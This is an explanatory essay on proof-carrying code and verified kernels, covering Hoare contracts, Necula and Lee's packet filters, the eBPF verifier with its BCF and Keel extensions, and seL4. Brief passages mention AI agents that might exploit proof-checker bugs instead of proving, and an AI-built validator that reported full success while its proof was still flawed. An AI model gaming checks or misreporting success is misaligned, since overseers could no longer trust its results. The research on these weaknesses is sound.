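# Proof-carrying code and hardware-enforced contracts for verifiable software and AI compliance

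## What a proof about software establishes

Proof-carrying code lets a recipient run software from a source it has no reason to trust. The recipient publishes a requirement for incoming programs. The producer, who may be a stranger or an AI system, sends a program with a mathematical proof that it meets the requirement. A small piece of software on the recipient's machine, called the proof checker, then tests whether each step of the proof follows a permitted rule of logic. The program runs only if it came with a proof and every step passes.

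The first working proof-carrying code system, in 1996, protected an operating-system kernel. Researchers have since proposed the same approach for AI systems and for the chips, laboratory machines and software agents through which they act. The attraction, as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro put it in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), is that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". That is true, but how reassuring it is depends on exactly what has been proved.

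George Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), divides the life of such a program into three stages. In certification, the producer compiles the program and constructs the proof, which may take a long time and need human help but happens only once. In validation, the recipient checks the proof. In execution, the recipient runs the program as often as it likes with no further checks. The proof shows that the code itself meets the recipient's safety requirement. A cryptographic signature is simpler but only establishes who sent the code, and as Necula points out, trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the code that arrives still meets the requirement, though it may be useless.

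### A heater and its contract

The requirement has to be written as a specification, a precise formal statement of what a program, device or action must or must not do. A specification attached to a component is called a contract. It has a precondition (what must hold before the component runs), a postcondition (what must hold when it finishes) and, where needed, invariants (what must keep holding along the way). Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if precondition P is true before program Q starts, postcondition R will be true when Q completes.

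Take a controller that heats a tank of liquid. The variable t holds the temperature in whole degrees. Each call of the heating routine fires the element for long enough to warm the tank by five degrees, and records the change as t := t + 5. Its contract is:

t ≤ 95 { t := t + 5 } t ≤ 100

To find out what needs proving, one works backwards from the postcondition. Hoare's axiom of assignment rests on a simple observation: whatever is to be true of t after the assignment must already be true, beforehand, of the expression t + 5. So one substitutes t + 5 for t in the postcondition and gets t + 5 ≤ 100. That has to hold before the routine runs. What the precondition supplies is t ≤ 95. The contract therefore holds if, for every t,

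t ≤ 95 implies t + 5 ≤ 100.

This formula is the verification condition. A program computes it from the code and the specification, and if it is true, the code meets the specification. The proof assumes t ≤ 95. Adding 5 to both sides preserves the inequality, so t + 5 ≤ 95 + 5 = 100. If the producer had written t := t + 6, the same substitution would have given "t ≤ 95 implies t + 6 ≤ 100", which is false at t = 95. A sound logic cannot prove a false formula, so the producer would have had no proof to send.

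In Necula's scheme, the producer computes the verification condition in order to prove it, and the recipient computes it again to check that the attached proof is a proof of that formula. Without this check, a producer could attach a valid proof of an unrelated statement.

A proof about a loop also needs an invariant. Suppose the controller repeats the routine as long as t ≤ 95. Nobody knows in advance how many passes that will take, so the producer states an invariant, here t ≤ 100, and proves that it holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. When the loop stops, its test has failed, so t is above 95 and, by the invariant, at most 100. According to Necula, certification is hard in general mainly because it requires finding strong enough invariants, as well as contracts for every function the code calls. Hoare adds that P {Q} R does not establish that Q ever finishes, so a heating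 routine that hangs forever satisfies any postcondition.

### What lies outside the proof

The proof above assumed integers of unlimited size, but a cheap controller might store t in a signed byte, which holds only values from −128 to 127. The routine is still safe there, because its precondition keeps the sum from exceeding 100. Suppose a programmer replaces the precondition with a test in the code that fires the element only if t + 5 ≤ 100. With unlimited integers, this test is equivalent to t ≤ 95, and the proof takes one line. In a byte that wraps around, however, 125 + 5 gives −126, so the test succeeds and the element fires in a tank already at 125 degrees.

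Hoare had seen this in 1969 and distinguished three ways for a machine to treat overflow. Under the first, an overflowing operation has no result and the program never completes; under the second, the result stays at the largest number available; under the third, it wraps around. The heater with the test in its code misfires only under the third. Whether it is safe thus depends on an axiom about the chip, and Hoare's advice was to state any such axiom openly as a precondition of using the program. The formal description of the processor and its surroundings in which a proof about code holds is the machine model. (Necula, for simplicity, leaves overflow out of the worked example in *Proof-Carrying Code*.)

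The proof concerns the variable t, a number in memory, rather than the liquid in the tank. If the temperature probe has come loose and reads 60 while the liquid is at 98, t satisfies the precondition and the proof is valid, but the next pulse takes the tank past 100. The tank can also pass 100 despite a valid proof if it is half empty and a pulse warms it by ten degrees. Proving anything about the liquid requires a world model, which is a formal description of the physical or social surroundings in which an action has its effects. Only measurement can show whether that description is accurate.

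A person also chose the limit of 100, and the proof would still be valid if the tank's lining failed at 80. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which adapts proof-carrying code to scientific arguments written by AI agents, acknowledges this limitation in its own checker, whose acceptance of an argument does not establish that the encoded claims are true, that the evidence is accurate or that the policy is suitable.

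Even in pure mathematics, where no physical system is involved, the specification has to be checked separately from the proof. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the statement and the proof separately. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the formal definition of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was that statement. Few specifications are easier to vet, because the definition fits on two lines and mathematicians have agreed for well over a century on what it should mean. A temperature limit has no such history of agreement behind it, and a rule for the conduct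 of an AI agent has even less.

### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

A formal proof is a list of lines, each either an axiom or the result of applying a named rule to earlier lines. A program can check the proof mechanically by looking at each line and the lines it depends on, so the work is roughly proportional to the proof's length. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a proof system with a 300-line Python verifier that runs in linear time.

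Finding a proof requires choosing each line. With just two options at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs of a hundred steps, or about 10³⁰. Splitting the goal into two separate fifty-step searches reduces the total to about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems that break a problem into sub-goals to do well. However, someone still has to find the right split.

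A proof can be much harder to find than to check. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years, but *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and that another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Longer proofs still take more computing resources to check. The faster checker needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, which no heater controller has.

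Because checking a proof takes no insight, it doesn't matter who or what found it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. The guarantee holds only if the checker, the specification, the machine model and the hardware are all correct. Together these form the trusted base, which designers usually try to keep small. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes an optimizer for programs in Scratch, a teaching language. The optimizer has 5,352 lines of untrusted code around its checker. The checker recomputes every fact it relies on, so a bug in those lines cannot cause a wrong acceptance, but an audit still found wrong acceptances.

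*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks all its proofs, and in other checkers, after AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner had not seen one do so unasked, but thought the real remedy was clearly to use checkers that come with a proof that they never accept a false statement. Breitner's own, con-leche, was the faster of Sutherland's two. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language, argues that Lean code carries an important signal, but that if an AI wrote it, people need to run some tests before relying on it.

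Some trusted base always remains. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the output of several automatic solvers. The trusted base still included compilers, proof kernels, a few parsers and the specifications, but it excluded the agents' code, tests and reports. That precaution was necessary, since one validator reported full success while its formal semantics still admitted a spurious proof.

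### Rice's theorem and the programs that stay out

Readers who know computability theory may object that no program can tell, in general, whether other programs behave correctly. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that every non-trivial property of program behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

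The heater shows why. Suppose someone had an algorithm that could always determine whether a program ever sets t above 100. Take any program A that leaves t alone, and write a new program that first runs A and then sets t to 101. The new program breaks the limit exactly when A finishes. The algorithm would therefore reveal, for any A whatever, whether A finishes, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do this. (Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem does not strictly bind them. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, and nobody is going to try them all.)

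Rice's theorem does not rule out proof-carrying code, because the recipient never has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The checker only has to determine whether a given proof is valid for a given program, which a short program can always do. If the logic is sound and the models are right, the checker rejects every unsafe program, because a false claim of safety has no proof. It also rejects some safe programs. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture in number theory and does something unsafe only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the search never finishes and the program is safe, but the producer has no proof to send until someone proves the conjecture.

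How much this matters in practice depends on the programs people want to run, and few of them are as contrived as that one. The producer can also change the code to make the proof easier. Necula suggests adding run-time checks, such as a bounds check before an array access. In the heater example, the line "if t ≤ 95 then t := t + 5" means the producer doesn't have to prove anything about where t came from. Proofs can also reduce the number of safe programs that are refused. The Linux kernel's automatic verifier for small user-loaded programs rejects some safe ones, and *Keel* (2026) is a design that lets a proof get a safe program accepted when the verifier's default analysis fails.

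### Keeping the check in the path

All of this assumes that the checker runs. The enforcement point is the part of a system that refuses to run code or perform an action when the proof is missing or wrong. In Necula's setting, keeping it in place is mostly not a problem, because the recipient owns the machine, wants the protection and has no motive to switch it off. But a rule about AI may well bind the machine's owner, such as a company that has agreed to run only approved programs on its own chips, and that owner could delete the checker.

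Secure enclaves and attestation are meant for this situation. A secure enclave is a region of a processor designed to protect code and data even from the machine's owner, so a checker inside it should be hard to remove or alter. Attestation is a message, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software running on it, so a remote regulator or customer can learn that the checker is in place. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Apple's and Intel's enclaves as existing examples, and to devices that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering. This hardware is meant to keep the check from being skipped, and it has no bearing on whether the specification is good.

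Four questions therefore apply to any system of this kind, whether it guards a kernel, a DNA synthesizer or an AI agent's payments:

1. Who wrote the specification? In the heater's case, whoever picked 100.
2. In what model of the machine or the world does the proof hold? A byte that wraps around and a probe that has come loose both break the heater's.
3. What checks the proof, and how much else has to be correct along with it?
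4. What stops someone from bypassing the check? For the heater, nothing so far: a technician with a screwdriver can wire the element straight to the mains.

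## Proof-carrying code in operating-system kernels, from 1996 to Linux today

An operating-system kernel has unrestricted access to a machine's memory and devices, and ordinary programs reach it only through a narrow interface. Crossing that interface takes time, so some jobs run much faster when part of the application's own code is inside the kernel. The classic example is the packet filter, a short routine that checks each incoming network packet and decides whether to pass it to an application. But code inside the kernel can overwrite any memory, so an untrusted filter could crash the machine or take control of it.

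In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried attaching safety proofs to code that runs inside the kernel. They wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor, and used a small theorem prover to show that each one was safe. Once the kernel had checked a filter's proof a single time, the filter could run at full speed as machine code.

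### The published policy

The kernel's designer writes and publishes the safety policy. The policy contains a procedure for computing a verification condition from machine code, the rules a proof may use, and a precondition stating what the kernel guarantees whenever it calls the code.

The procedure uses a machine model in which Necula and Lee described the Alpha's instructions formally and added two checks that the real chip lacks. A load from address a proceeds only if rd(a) holds, meaning that the program may read that address, and a store to a proceeds only if wr(a) holds, meaning that the program may both read and write it. If a check fails, the model has no next state and the program is stuck, which never happens to a safe program. Once a proof has shown that every check would succeed, the real chip can run the program without the checks. The model leaves out caches, timing and interrupts.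 Necula and Lee argue that a complete description of the processor would be extremely complex and probably difficult to trust.

Their worked example is smaller than a packet filter. Suppose the kernel keeps a table with two eight-byte words for each process, a tag and a data word. A process may read both of its words, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel lets the process install code, which it calls with the address of the tag in register r0. Writing mem[a] for the contents of memory at address a, the precondition is:

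- r0 holds a valid 64-bit value;
- rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8) hold;
- if mem[r0] ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8) holds.

The program below adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. The right-hand column gives the condition that must hold just before each instruction.

| | Instruction | Condition before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8), rd(r0 + 8 − 8), and if mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 then wr(r0 + 8) |
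| 2 | r0 := mem[r0 + 8] | rd(r0 + 8), rd(r1 − 8), and if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 3 | r2 := mem[r1 − 8] | rd(r1 − 8), and if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, jump to 7 | if r2 ≠ 0 then wr(r1) |
| 6 | mem[r1] := r0 | wr(r1) |
| 7 | return | none |

The column fills from the bottom up, by the same backward substitution as in the heater example. This policy has no postcondition, so nothing has to hold before the return. The store in line 6 adds the condition that its address is writable. The jump in line 5 limits that condition to the case where r2 is not zero. Each load adds the condition that its address is readable and, in the existing condition, replaces the register it fills with the contents of memory at that address. The verification condition is that the precondition implies the condition in the top row for every value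 of r0 and every state of memory.

Every part of the top row matches something in the precondition, except that the top row has r0 + 8 − 8 where the precondition has r0. The two are always equal in ordinary arithmetic, but Alpha registers wrap around at 2⁶⁴. The policy's rule for this simplification applies only if r0 is a valid register value, which is why the precondition includes that requirement.

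### Proof checking as type checking

The proof is written in a notation called the Edinburgh Logical Framework, in which each formula is a type and a proof of the formula is an expression of that type. Rules of logic are functions. For example, the rule that lets one conclude Q from "P implies Q" and P is a function that takes proofs of those two formulas and returns a proof of Q. Giving it a proof of something else is a type error, like passing text to a function that expects a number. The kernel checks the whole proof by checking that the expression has the verification condition as its type.

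Type checking in this framework follows a few simple rules, and Necula and Lee implemented it in about five pages of C. They pointed out that programmers who did not trust the published version could easily write their own. Checking the proof for the table program took 1.4 milliseconds.

If an attacker changes line 6 of the same program so that it writes to r1 + 8, which lies in the next process's entry, the kernel refuses the program. The kernel computes its formula from the code it receives, and that formula now requires wr(r0 + 16). The precondition does not supply this, so the enclosed proof no longer proves the formula. If the attacker instead changes the 1 in line 4 to a 2, the old proof still passes, because line 4 contributes nothing to the formula. The kernel then runs a program that adds the wrong number but touches only memory that the process was allowed to touch. A damaged proof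 fails the type check or proves some other formula, so the kernel refuses the program. If the attacker changes both code and proof so that they match, the new program is also safe.

### Speed against the alternatives

For packet filters, Necula and Lee copied the safety rules of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), then the usual mechanism. A filter may read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, jump only forwards and leave reserved registers alone. Because it can only jump forwards, a filter cannot loop and always finishes. The precondition also requires the packet to be at least 64 bytes long and not to overlap the scratch area.

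| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The prover, which Necula and Lee called "admittedly a toy", found each proof in five to ten seconds when it could do so without help. Sometimes it could not finish a proof until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic, which it then kept for later proofs.

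Hand-optimised code could still be proved safe. In the TCP filter, the position of the port number depends on a header length stored in the packet itself. The obvious way to calculate it is to extract a byte, mask it, multiply by 4 and add 16. The filter instead shifts a 64-bit word right by 46 places, masks with 60 and adds 16 to get the same answer in fewer steps. The result can be as large as 76, but the packet may be only 64 bytes long, so no safety proof exists unless the filter compares the position with the packet's length before loading from it.

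Necula and Lee compared their proof-carrying filters with three other ways of running untrusted code. BPF interpreted each filter and checked memory accesses at run time, and its filters took about ten times as long per packet. Software fault isolation inserts checks into the machine code before memory operations. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than the fault-isolation filters, which also had to use a looser policy that let them read a whole 2,048-byte segment whatever the packet's length. Filters in Modula-3, a type-safe language, were slower too, partly because programmers couldn't specify in the language that packets are at least 64 bytes long, so the compiler kept many bounds checks.

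Checking the proof was the slow part, but the TCP filter then ran fast enough to make up the time after 1,200 packets against BPF, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against fault isolation. The Carnegie Mellon network where Necula and Lee recorded their traffic carried about a thousand packets a second, so this would take between about one second and half a minute. However, these figures come from replaying recorded packets outside a live kernel, with filters of at most 47 instructions.

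Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an IP header. Its eight-instruction loop made it harder to certify, because they had to write the loop invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the system's standard C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They warned that a proof could in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, mostly in long runs of conditional jumps, though none of their examples did so.

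### Letting the compiler write the proof

A compiler for a type-safe language can readily supply invariants because it has already determined which registers hold integers, lists or addresses. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) defines a certifying compiler as one that either fails or returns compiled code and a proof that the code meets a specification. The recipient can check the proof without knowing how the compiler works. Necula and Lee had tried a toy version of such a compiler by 1996.

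If the specification is only type safety, so that a program never uses an integer as an address, for instance, the proof can shrink to a set of annotations. In typed assembly language, machine code carries type annotations and the recipient runs a type checker over it. The bytecode verifier in Java, which checks programs in a portable instruction set before they run, works in much the same way. For richer properties, the compiler also needs a proof that the source program has them, and someone has to provide it. (AI systems took on a related job in 2026, writing proofs about the machine code of existing libraries.)

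Using types in this way enlarges the trusted base. In the 1997 study, Necula let programmers link hand-written Alpha code into programs in the language ML, under a safety policy that included typing rules as axioms. Under one rule, roughly, a nonzero value of type "list" is an address the program may read, with the first element stored there and the rest of the list in the next word. The rule is correct only if the ML compiler lays lists out that way. If the rule had been wrong, the checker would still have certified programs that corrupt memory. *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* starts from this weakness. According to its abstract, ordinary proofs certify safety "only if there is no bug in the typing rules".

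Andrew Appel of Princeton University proposed a remedy in 2001 called foundational proof-carrying code. Its only axioms are the basic rules of mathematical logic. The producer defines the machine's instructions and safety in that logic, and must prove each typing rule as a theorem about the machine before using it. A wrong rule about lists would have no proof. The checker no longer contains anything specific to ML or its compiler, and can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system with a total trusted base of under 2,700 lines of code, an order of magnitude less than in other proof-carrying systems.

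However, foundational proofs are much harder to construct. According to Princeton University's project overview, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a 2010 paper combined all the pieces, nine years after Appel's proposal.

### Why bytecode and signatures won

Commercial systems mostly did not use proofs. Java checked types when it loaded a program and checked other properties, such as array bounds, at run time. Other vendors signed their code.

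The burden on programmers was probably the main reason. A Java programmer gets the benefit of the bytecode verifier without doing anything, whereas a producer of proof-carrying code in 1996 needed a theorem prover and sometimes a hand-written invariant. Necula and Lee listed the automation of proofs among the most serious obstacles to widespread use. (Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to extend the idea to AI depends on AI removing this obstacle.) Signatures are easier still, and Necula and Lee expected them to be faster to check than proofs and much faster to produce. Their main objection was that a signature identifies the sender but does not show that the code is safe. They also noted that managing and transmitting the keys adds overhead. For a company that ships its own code to its own customers, neither may have seemed a great drawback. Most people also wanted little more than type safety,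 which does not need a full proof.

Linux uses a bytecode verifier, and its developers are still working on signatures. Borkmann (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next 0/5] Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, describes a scheme in which the signature covers a small loader program, which compares the remaining data with a stored hash. Critics have repeatedly objected that the kernel itself never verifies that data. A rival scheme also existed in May 2026, and Singh (2026), in *[PATCH bpf-next 00/13] Signed BPF + IPE Policies*, asked for "one signing scheme, please".

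### The Linux verifier

This bytecode, called eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), descends from the mechanism that ran ten times slower than the filters with proofs. Programmers now use it for networking, tracing, security and storage as well as packet filtering. The kernel translates eBPF programs to native code, which avoids the slowdown of interpretation, but first the eBPF verifier has to establish that each program stays within its memory and terminates. An administrator can still load an ordinary kernel module, which does not go through this verifier.

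The producer supplies no proof, so the verifier must analyze the program itself, inside the kernel and quickly. It follows the possible paths through the program and approximates the contents of each register. It tracks the range the register's value lies in and whether each bit is certainly 0, certainly 1 or unknown. Because it describes each register separately, it loses relations between registers.

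*Keel* gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects for this reason. The program writes two stack traces into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position u and has room for 800 − u bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. The verifier records that u and 800 − u each lie between 0 and 800. It adds the two ranges, gets an end position of up to 1,600, and rejects the program. Programmers have to rearrange correct code until it passes, and a harmless change in the compiler's output can make it fail again.

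The verifier also accepts some unsafe programs. In *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) searched the kernel's change history for 2021 and 2022 and found 22 security-related bugs in the verifier. One was a missing check on pointer values that let an ordinary user read and write kernel memory and so gain full control of the machine. LWN reported in April 2025 that the developer Daniel Xu had counted at least 73 bug fixes between kernel versions 6.3 and 6.13 that touched only the verifier's main source file. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that translates the verifier's C code for tracking values into logical formulas and automatically checks whether the tracking is sound. Its developers ran it on 16 kernel versions.

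More precise analysis would reject fewer safe programs, but it would also add code to a component that already has too many bugs. Proof-carrying code was supposed to solve this problem.

### BCF, a proof on request

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su designed the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only where the verifier cannot establish safety by itself. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf* proposed it to the Linux developers on 6 November 2025 with a worked example.

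The program in the example takes a random 32-bit number x and computes

t = (x s>> 31) & −134.

The operation "s>> 31" shifts x right by 31 places and fills the gap with copies of its sign bit. The result is 32 zeros (0) if x is not negative and 32 ones (−1) if it is. A bitwise AND with −134 then gives t, which is 0 in the first case and −134 in the second. The program next tests whether t is greater than −1 and whether it differs from −136. If neither is true, it reads a register that has never been filled, which the kernel forbids. Since t is never −136, the program never reads that register.

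The verifier still rejects it. After the "and" operation, the verifier's description of t has a 0 wherever −134 has a 0, and "unknown" everywhere else. The numbers −134 and −136 differ in a single bit, which is 1 in −134 and 0 in −136. The description marks that bit as unknown, so it allows −136. It doesn't record that all the unknown bits are copies of the same sign bit and must therefore be equal.

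In BCF, the kernel does not give up at this point. It goes back over the instructions that led there and writes down the exact expression for t, with no approximation. It then forms the condition for reaching the forbidden read:

t ≤ −1 and t = −136.

The kernel sends this formula to a process outside the kernel, which passes it to cvc5, an automatic solver. The solver finds that no x satisfies the formula and returns a proof of 715 steps and 17,244 bytes. The kernel checks the proof, drops the impossible path, finishes its analysis and loads the program it was analyzing. As in 1996, the kernel itself computes the formula that the proof must address.

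A person can prove this in two lines, one for each sign of x. The 17-kilobyte proof is about 240 times as large as the program, which has nine instructions of eight bytes each. The proofs of 1996 were about three times as large as their code. Some of the bulk probably comes from bit-blasting, which replaces a 32-bit number with 32 separate true-or-false variables.

The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, none of which the kernel has to trust. The checker has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules. According to Sun, two rules would be enough in theory, and the others keep proofs short.

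Sun and Su tried BCF on 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of them (79%). The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check. That is fine for loading a program once, though a thousand times longer than any check in Necula and Lee's table.

The maintainers responded cautiously. In a message beginning "This is not a review yet", Alexei Starovoitov (2025), in *Re: [PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf* asked why the project's collection held some 1,500 program files when the paper mentioned 512, and what kinds of failure they represented beyond three examples. Many of those Starovoitov had looked at were similar. Sun (2025) replied that the 1,588 files included the same sources compiled with different settings, and that 512 remained after removing those the verifier analysed in the same way. Sun could offer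 only a rough list of error messages, not a full classification. The 79% may therefore partly reflect a few common patterns, which the maintainers could perhaps handle with small changes to the existing verifier.

Linux does not appear to have merged BCF. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), an abstract for an October 2026 Linux developers' conference, describes a kernel that still both finds and checks its own safety arguments.

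### Thirteen bugs in the checker

The whole scheme depends on those 5,000 lines. *Keel*, from Rutgers University, reports 13 bugs found while formalising them. Some of the rules for rewriting expressions were unsound. Some proof steps were never checked, because the checker read in the premises and then accepted whatever conclusion the user had supplied. Other bugs made the kernel read or write outside its own data. The team also forged proofs that "refuted" satisfiable formulas, so that an unsafe program would pass a safety check. Wrong rules in the trusted base, which Appel had worried about, were now a practical way to attack a kernel.

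The replacement checker, Keel, comes with a proof, written in Lean, that it accepts a refutation only if the formula has no solution. The Lean proof covers the C code as well as the underlying algorithm. It also shows that checking takes time and memory proportional to the size of the input, so a malicious proof cannot tie up the kernel. The rewriting rules are in a table of 164 entries, each with a separate proof of soundness, and a developer can add an entry without changing the others. On a test set of 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted every proof that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's had rejected. It was also 1.3 times as fast.

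Keel's guarantee still assumes that several components are correct, including the C compiler and the part of the Linux verifier that produces the formula. BCF itself has a larger gap, because the kernel requests a proof only when the ordinary analysis fails. If a bug in that analysis makes it accept an unsafe program, the checker never runs. BCF therefore helps only with safe programs that the verifier would otherwise reject. Sun and Su address wrongly accepted programs separately in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* (2025), by enforcing the verifier's conclusions while they run. They report that this slows programs by 1.2% on average and makes the trusted code 4.5 times smaller.

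Other designs are closer to the 1996 approach and have the producer prove everything in advance. In *VEP* (2025), programmers annotate their C code with conditions. The tool proves those conditions outside the kernel, then compiles the code, annotations and proofs into bytecode for a small checker in the kernel. The proofs are long here too. Proving that adding 1 to a whole number from 0 to 99 gives at most 100, the heater problem with different numbers, takes 138 lines. The tool can often generate loop invariants itself, but complex programs still need some written by hand.

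Fink and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have a prototype for a subset of eBPF, in which the proof supplies the loop invariants and the kernel only checks them. They identify the safety policy as a central design problem. Necula and Lee could write theirs in a few lines of logic because a packet filter accesses only one packet and one scratch area. A policy for eBPF has to cover every kernel resource that a program can use, and it has to change whenever the kernel does. Fink's group is asking the eBPF developers whether anyone could maintain such a policy.

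### The functions that no proof covers

The packet filters of 1996 did not call other code. An eBPF program does much of its work by calling helper functions, which are ordinary kernel routines written in C. The verifier examines the program and the arguments it passes, up to a point, but not what the helper then does. Jia and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of verification, however good the verifier gets.

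They counted 249 helper functions in Linux 5.18, with about 50 new ones arriving every two years. Just over half of the helpers call at least 30 other kernel functions, and about a third call at least 500. They found 18 security-related bugs in helpers during the same two years in which they found 22 in the verifier.

Jia and colleagues also wrote programs that pass verification but violate the guarantees it is supposed to provide. One calls a helper named bpf_sys_bpf with a data structure that contains a null pointer. The verifier does not check that pointer, and the kernel crashes when the helper follows it. The same bug also let an attacker read arbitrary kernel memory. Another program nests calls to a helper that runs loops. It would eventually terminate, as the verifier is supposed to guarantee, but the researchers let it run for 800 seconds, long enough to stall parts of the kernel,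 and calculated that a version with deeper nesting would run for millions of years.

They propose dropping the verifier. Programmers would write extensions in the safe part of Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. A trusted compiler would sign the result, and run-time mechanisms such as timers would stop programs that run too long. Because Rust is more expressive, extensions would need fewer helper functions, but the kernel would have to trust the compiler, which Necula and Lee had set out to avoid.

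The objection also applies to proof-carrying code. A proof about a program that calls a helper shows that the program meets the helper's precondition, but it assumes that the helper does what its contract says. Someone could also prove each helper correct, but for bpf_sys_bpf the proof would have to cover code that can reach more than 4,800 kernel functions.

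## The seL4 kernel and the assumptions behind its proof

Nobody is likely to prove thousands of interdependent Linux functions correct by hand, but a kernel can be much smaller than Linux. A microkernel contains only the code that must run with the processor's full privileges, such as the code that switches between programs, controls which memory each one can use and passes messages between them. Device drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs. The best-known kernel with a full proof is seL4, a microkernel from Sydney. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

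Unlike the recipient of proof-carrying code, a device that runs seL4 never receives the proof. The developers checked it in advance with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing proofs and checking every step. The code and proofs are public, so anyone can repeat the check. A running seL4 kernel is also an enforcement point, because programs can access each other's memory only through permissions that it controls.

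### Functional correctness and refinement

The packet filters of 1996 only had to stay within their memory, so a filter that passed the wrong packets still counted as safe. Functional correctness is a much stronger property, which means that an abstract specification allows every behaviour of the C code, including its results.

The seL4 team wrote this specification and connected it to the code through an intermediate level. The scheduler, which chooses the thread (roughly, the running program) that gets the processor next, shows how the levels differ:

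- In the abstract specification, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing.
- In the executable specification, which the team generated from a prototype in the language Haskell, it searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first thread that is ready.
- The C code does the same search with arrays and pointers.

Suppose thread A has priority 100, thread B has priority 200, both are ready, and thread D is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick A, B or the idle thread. The executable specification allows only B, so the C code must pick B. Each level may narrow the choices of the level above but may not add any, a relationship called refinement.

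To prove it, the team defined a relation R between the states of two neighbouring levels. R might link a tree in the abstract specification, for example, to a linked list that stores the same information in memory. Then they proved, for every possible step, that

if R(σ, s) holds and the lower level can go from s to s′, the upper level can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

Applying this at each step shows that every run of the C code has a matching run of the specification. In the model, programs outside the kernel may do anything, so the theorem also covers malicious programs.

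A refinement proof is only as informative as its top-level specification. seL4's abstract specification allows a scheduler that always picks the idle thread, so that no program ever runs, and only the executable specification rules this out. Klein and colleagues concede that the code may have "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They argue that people can reason about the abstract specification more easily because it is a third of the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts.

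### What the proof cost

Most of the work went into invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. One group concerns deleting objects. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must confirm that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so seL4 checks a single pointer. The kernel controls access through capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name an object and the holder's rights over it, and it keeps a tree recording which capability came from which. If the capability for a block has no descendants in the tree, the kernel can reuse the block.

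The proof that this check is enough combines several invariants. Every object that refers to others has at least one capability pointing to it. If the object lies in the block, that capability must descend from the block's own. A block whose capability has no descendants therefore contains no such objects. Whenever one object refers to another, references also lead back from the second to the first, so no leftover reference can point into the block. Every kernel operation has to preserve these invariants, including operations unrelated to deletion.

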